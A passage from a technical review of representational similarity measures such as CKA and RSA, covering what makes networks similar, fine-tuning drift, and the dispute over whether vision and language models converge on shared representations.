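Irrelevant features could also mislead RSA. When responses came directly from the features, increasing the correlations among irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced RSA's accuracy from 91.6 to 76.1 per cent, while regression's accuracy barely changed. Regression can give irrelevant features a weight of zero, but standard RSA includes them in every distance, so it can rank a model that contains all the right features below a competing model. RSA is more suitable when the hypothesis is about the whole arrangement of stimuli, or when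 a researcher has only similarity judgements and can't use regression.

### What makes networks more similar

Controlled training experiments can show why two networks have a high score. Li, Vu and colleagues (*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, 2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how much training data they shared. For image classifiers and small language models, CKA generally rose with the overlap, on both familiar and new kinds of data. The results were less consistent for a small image-generating network.

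Li and colleagues then varied how much two networks' tasks overlapped while keeping the images the same. Each image had a shape, a digit and a colour. With no overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared, for example shape and digit in one network and shape and colour in the other. With full overlap, both learned all three. CKA rose with the overlap, so networks trained on identical images can differ because they learned different tasks. The number of classes also grew, from about ten to 800, and learning finer distinctions may by itself have made the networks more similar.

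In another experiment, the networks were trained on some of the same classes, with the same images for those classes. This overlap usually raised CKA, but on CIFAR-100 and another dataset with many classes, CKA on familiar images fell as the overlap increased.

A later version of the work, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), includes larger language models. The effects of shared data and tasks were clear for classifiers but weaker for models that generate text. Vision models with more similar representations were also more vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. This is some evidence that representational similarity matters for behaviour, although shared training could cause both the similarity and the shared vulnerability.

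These results make it hard to infer from a high score alone that two networks converged because they learned the same facts about the world. The similarity may come from training on the same examples or labels.

### Tracking changes during fine-tuning

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself avoids some of these problems, because both versions have the same architecture and tokeniser and the earlier one is a natural baseline.

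*RL's Razor* used this comparison to study two ways of teaching a language model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model generates itself. The paper took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task. Its version of CKNNA, the neighbour-based variant of CKA, gave a score of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

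The supervised models also lost more of their earlier abilities, which fits the larger change in their representations. But neighbours that aren't shared don't lower the paper's version of CKNNA, so the score of 0.94 doesn't show that most paragraphs kept the same neighbours.

A change in activations is also an imperfect guide to what a model has forgotten. In a smaller experiment with images of handwritten digits and clothing, the best predictor of forgetting was the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task, which explained 96 per cent of the variation. Two measures of how far the activations had moved explained 52 to 55 per cent. Those measures were simple distances, so the experiment doesn't test CKA itself. Still, testing an ability directly is the better way to learn whether fine-tuning has damaged it, and CKA can be used to find the layers that changed.

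### Testing claims about mechanism

Defenders of CKA and RSA can accept most of these criticisms, because the scores are meant to measure geometry. CKA should fall when a class moves far from the others, since the arrangement of inputs has changed, and it should stay the same when neurons become more specialised without changing that arrangement. Bertram and colleagues agree that nobody intended these measures to establish that two networks share the same circuits. They regard their results as limiting what people can conclude from the scores, and recommend also reporting how the neurons are organised.

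This reply seems right, but it also means that a high score alone doesn't show that two networks work in the same way. To support that claim, researchers need to change something in the networks and test a prediction about the result. If networks A and B both appear to use size to recognise trucks, a researcher could remove the size information from the chosen layer of each network and check whether both then make the same mistakes. If only A's accuracy falls, B was using something else, even if the two layers had a CKA of 0.99.

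A researcher who can't alter the networks can test them on pictures of unusually small trucks and unusually large cars, which would show whether both rely on size. CKA can help choose which layers to test and which pairs of networks to compare, but the researcher's predictions about the results need to be specific enough that one network's behavior could contradict them.

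## A worked dispute: do vision and language models converge?

Researchers disagree about whether vision and language models, as they improve, come to represent the world in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from a single set of 1,024 captioned pictures. Changing the number of pictures, the way captions are paired with them, or the similarity score can change the answer.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

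Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same reality, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure behind both. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

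They also prove convergence for an idealised world made of discrete events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its activations f end up satisfying

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{\Pr(x_a,x_b)}{\Pr(x_a)\,\Pr(x_b)}+c,$$

where $\Pr(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and c is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information, pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The kernel matrices K and L then differ only by a constant, which centring removes, so linear CKA is exactly 1. In this idealised world, the two networks agree on every distance as well as on which inputs are neighbours.

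The experiment tested a weaker claim. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, using the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10, and kept the highest result. They chose this score after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind.

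The score rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, and better vision models also scored higher. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each input's ten neighbours. By chance, they would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

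### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. To correct for the models' width and depth, they calibrated every score against shuffled captions, including the search for the best layers. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
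| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. So the models shared some overall arrangement, but there was little sign that this similarity increased as language models improved.

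Gröger and colleagues also varied the bandwidth of RBF CKA. At a bandwidth of 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and most pairs of models did no better than chance. Since a kernel this narrow is sensitive to exact distances between close inputs, they concluded that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. This is weaker than agreeing on all distances, which would guarantee agreement on neighbours too. They call their claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

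The evidence against shared distances is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. The test used such a small bandwidth that a few near-duplicates could dominate the score and hide agreement about ordinary neighbours. Significant alignment returned at bandwidths of 0.5 and above, although it levelled off among the stronger models.

The result for debiased CKA is also puzzling, because subtracting a small chance threshold wouldn't normally turn a correlation of 0.65 into −0.01. With 1,024 inputs, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so the threshold should usually be low even after a search over many layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the CKA trend, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. It also points out that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis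 comes from neighbour overlap, one of the loosest kinds of agreement, although the hypothesis claims the strictest kind.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the division into local and global agreement, separating the scale of a comparison from what is compared. It examines both local neighbourhoods and a skeleton of links that joins all the inputs. Relations between inputs converged at both scales, but convergence weakened as the test required closer agreement on distances. These results support Gröger and colleagues' doubts about distances, but not their claim that convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods.

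*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives a different kind of evidence for the original hypothesis. For each word, it found the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models mostly agreed up to a rotation, which preserves distances. The paper then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's activations for one region of a picture, which changed the object the vision–language model reported there. This intervention is stronger evidence of shared function than a similarity score, but the vision–language model had already learned to connect pictures with words, so the result is less informative about models trained on pictures alone.

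### Fifteen million candidates

Koepke and colleagues accept that the neighbour score is well above chance but question what it measures with so few pictures. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model may each pick the second car as the nearest neighbour of the first. In a much larger set, the two models might make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model picking a car photographed from the same angle and the language model picking a caption about the same make of car.

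To test this, they kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and let each model look for neighbours in a much larger collection, after removing duplicates. The models were DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The score stayed stable when k was always 1 per cent of the candidates. But 1 per cent of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, which could include most of the cars in the collection.

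A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance for 15 million candidates, whereas 0.135 was only about 14 times chance for 1,024. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the larger test gives stronger evidence of shared structure. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a small overlap far above chance shows partial agreement, not convergence. This objection to the strong form of the hypothesis seems right, but partial agreement could still be increasing.

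The harder task alone doesn't explain the decline. As the collection grew to a million, the score at k = 1 stayed within 0.59–0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and within 0.35–0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Scores between models of the same kind fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language fell by a factor of about 50. The pattern held with stronger models, with models from other families, and with a new search for the best layers at each size. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions averaging 478 words raised the scores but didn't stop the decline.

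With a million candidates and k = 10, stronger language models no longer scored clearly higher, but the trend returned when k was 1 per cent of the candidates.

### Several captions for one picture

The idealised proof assumes one caption per picture, but people can describe a picture in many ways. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what we see and read. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, replies that cases where models converge are more revealing than cases where they don't, because scientists look for universals.

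Koepke and colleagues tested the one-to-one assumption with a dataset that has 11 generated captions for each picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. As they added captions for each picture, the neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. Adding pictures for each prompt lowered it from 0.119 to 0.012.

These drops don't show that the models disagree more. If a picture has 11 captions, the nearest neighbours of one caption are often the other ten. The picture appears only once in the vision model's data, so its nearest neighbours have to be other pictures. Linear CKA on the same activations stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 with extra captions and between 0.63 and 0.66 with extra pictures. RSA was also stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drops as a limitation of the neighbour score, not as evidence against convergence.

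Extra captions can even raise the measured alignment if researchers combine them into one row. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, averaging more captions improved predictions of language activations from vision activations, up to about ten captions per picture. Averaging several pictures generated from each caption improved predictions of vision activations from language activations, up to about seven pictures. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found a similar benefit from using all ten captions for each video.

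Caption wording can also create or hide a trend with model size. Kutlu found that CKA between Pythia language models and a vision model fell as the Pythia models grew. Much of the decline occurred because larger models' activations differed more between captions of the same scene. With only one caption per picture, researchers could mistake this sensitivity to wording for divergence from the vision model.

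### Do stronger models still align better?

If models are converging, newer language models should continue the original trend. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if guessing the newer models' average alignment for every model would have been better.

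On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. The newer models were more capable, but their alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. Calibrated CKA and RSA gave negative values on all six tests. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the results don't cover stronger models released since.

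Herbst and colleagues argue that poor captions hide the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captioned pictures. On the Wikipedia set, the correlation between alignment and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 0.46. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set with detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 when the researchers shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than length.

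The trend also depended on the ability tested. On DOCCI, alignment correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on mathematics problems. This makes sense if language models align with vision models through knowledge of objects and scenes, which contributes little to arithmetic. It also means a plateau on a mathematics test is weak evidence against convergence.

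These results are good evidence against the claim that the trend has ended, but they don't address the argument about larger collections, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours. The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 on the sets with better captions, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of models of the same kind. The results therefore support growing agreement about the nearest 1 per cent of inputs, but they don't show whether it extends to finer detail.

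### Local neighbours or broad categories?

Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that remains after calibration as local because it concerns each input's ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because ten is about 1 per cent of the 1,024 inputs, and the agreement mostly disappears in smaller neighbourhoods. They suggest that the neighbour score and the CKA trend, which did not remain after calibration, both reflect the same broad overlap.

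The larger collections support Koepke and colleagues' description, but broad categories can't easily explain the trend. Gröger and colleagues found the clearest growth at k = 10, with a flatter trend at k = 100. If better language models mainly became better at separating broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, linear CKA should show the improvement most clearly. A plausible explanation is that even weaker models already share the broadest distinctions, and stronger ones gain agreement on intermediate distinctions, such as those between kinds of vehicle but not individual models of car.

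Koepke and colleagues investigated the missing agreement using ImageNet photographs with detailed machine-written captions. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level between vision models, but RSA reached only 51 to 58 per cent. They then kept only the three largest principal components of each model's activations. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with these components and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. CKA barely changed, because the three components accounted for 80 per cent of its weight. For pairs of models of the same kind, restoring the other components lowered either score by at most 0.02, so the smaller components contain structure rather than just noise. Models of the same kind share this structure, but it differs between vision and language models.

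Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models differ least in broad structure. For class averages, RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models, so they still agreed substantially, though not fully, on finer detail.

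### A test that could settle it

Both language models in Koepke and colleagues' test read the same caption, which gives them an advantage over a vision–language pair. Some of the gap between 0.6 and nearly zero could therefore come from the shared captions.

Giving two language models different captions of the same pictures, as Kutlu does, would measure how much incomplete captions lower the neighbour score. If the two models' score also collapsed with a million candidates, incomplete captions could account for much of the drop between vision and language models. If it stayed close to 0.6, the difference between vision and language would be a better explanation. The Wikipedia collection could supply many of the captions, since about a quarter of its 2.5 million distinct pictures have more than one, although some are duplicates.

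The score from this comparison would also be a fairer ceiling for vision–language pairs. Researchers could divide the vision–language score by this ceiling for neighbourhoods from 1 per cent of the collection down to a few inputs, and repeat this for increasingly capable language models. Choosing the layers on a separate set of pictures would avoid the dispute about calibrating a maximum. Computing debiased CKA on the same layers, with the same ceiling, would test whether the overall arrangement is also converging.

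The three positions predict different results:

| Position | Neighbour score relative to the ceiling | Debiased CKA relative to the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platonic (Huh and colleagues) | rises with ability at every neighbourhood size | rises with ability |
| Aristotelian (Gröger and colleagues) | rises with ability, including in small neighbourhoods | does not rise |
| Coarse overlap (Koepke and colleagues) | stays low in small neighbourhoods, whatever the ability | levels off below the ceiling |

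The neighbour score in small neighbourhoods matters most for deciding between the two critiques. If it rose clearly with model ability, that would favour Gröger and colleagues. If it stayed near zero while two language models given different captions still agreed, that would favour Koepke and colleagues.
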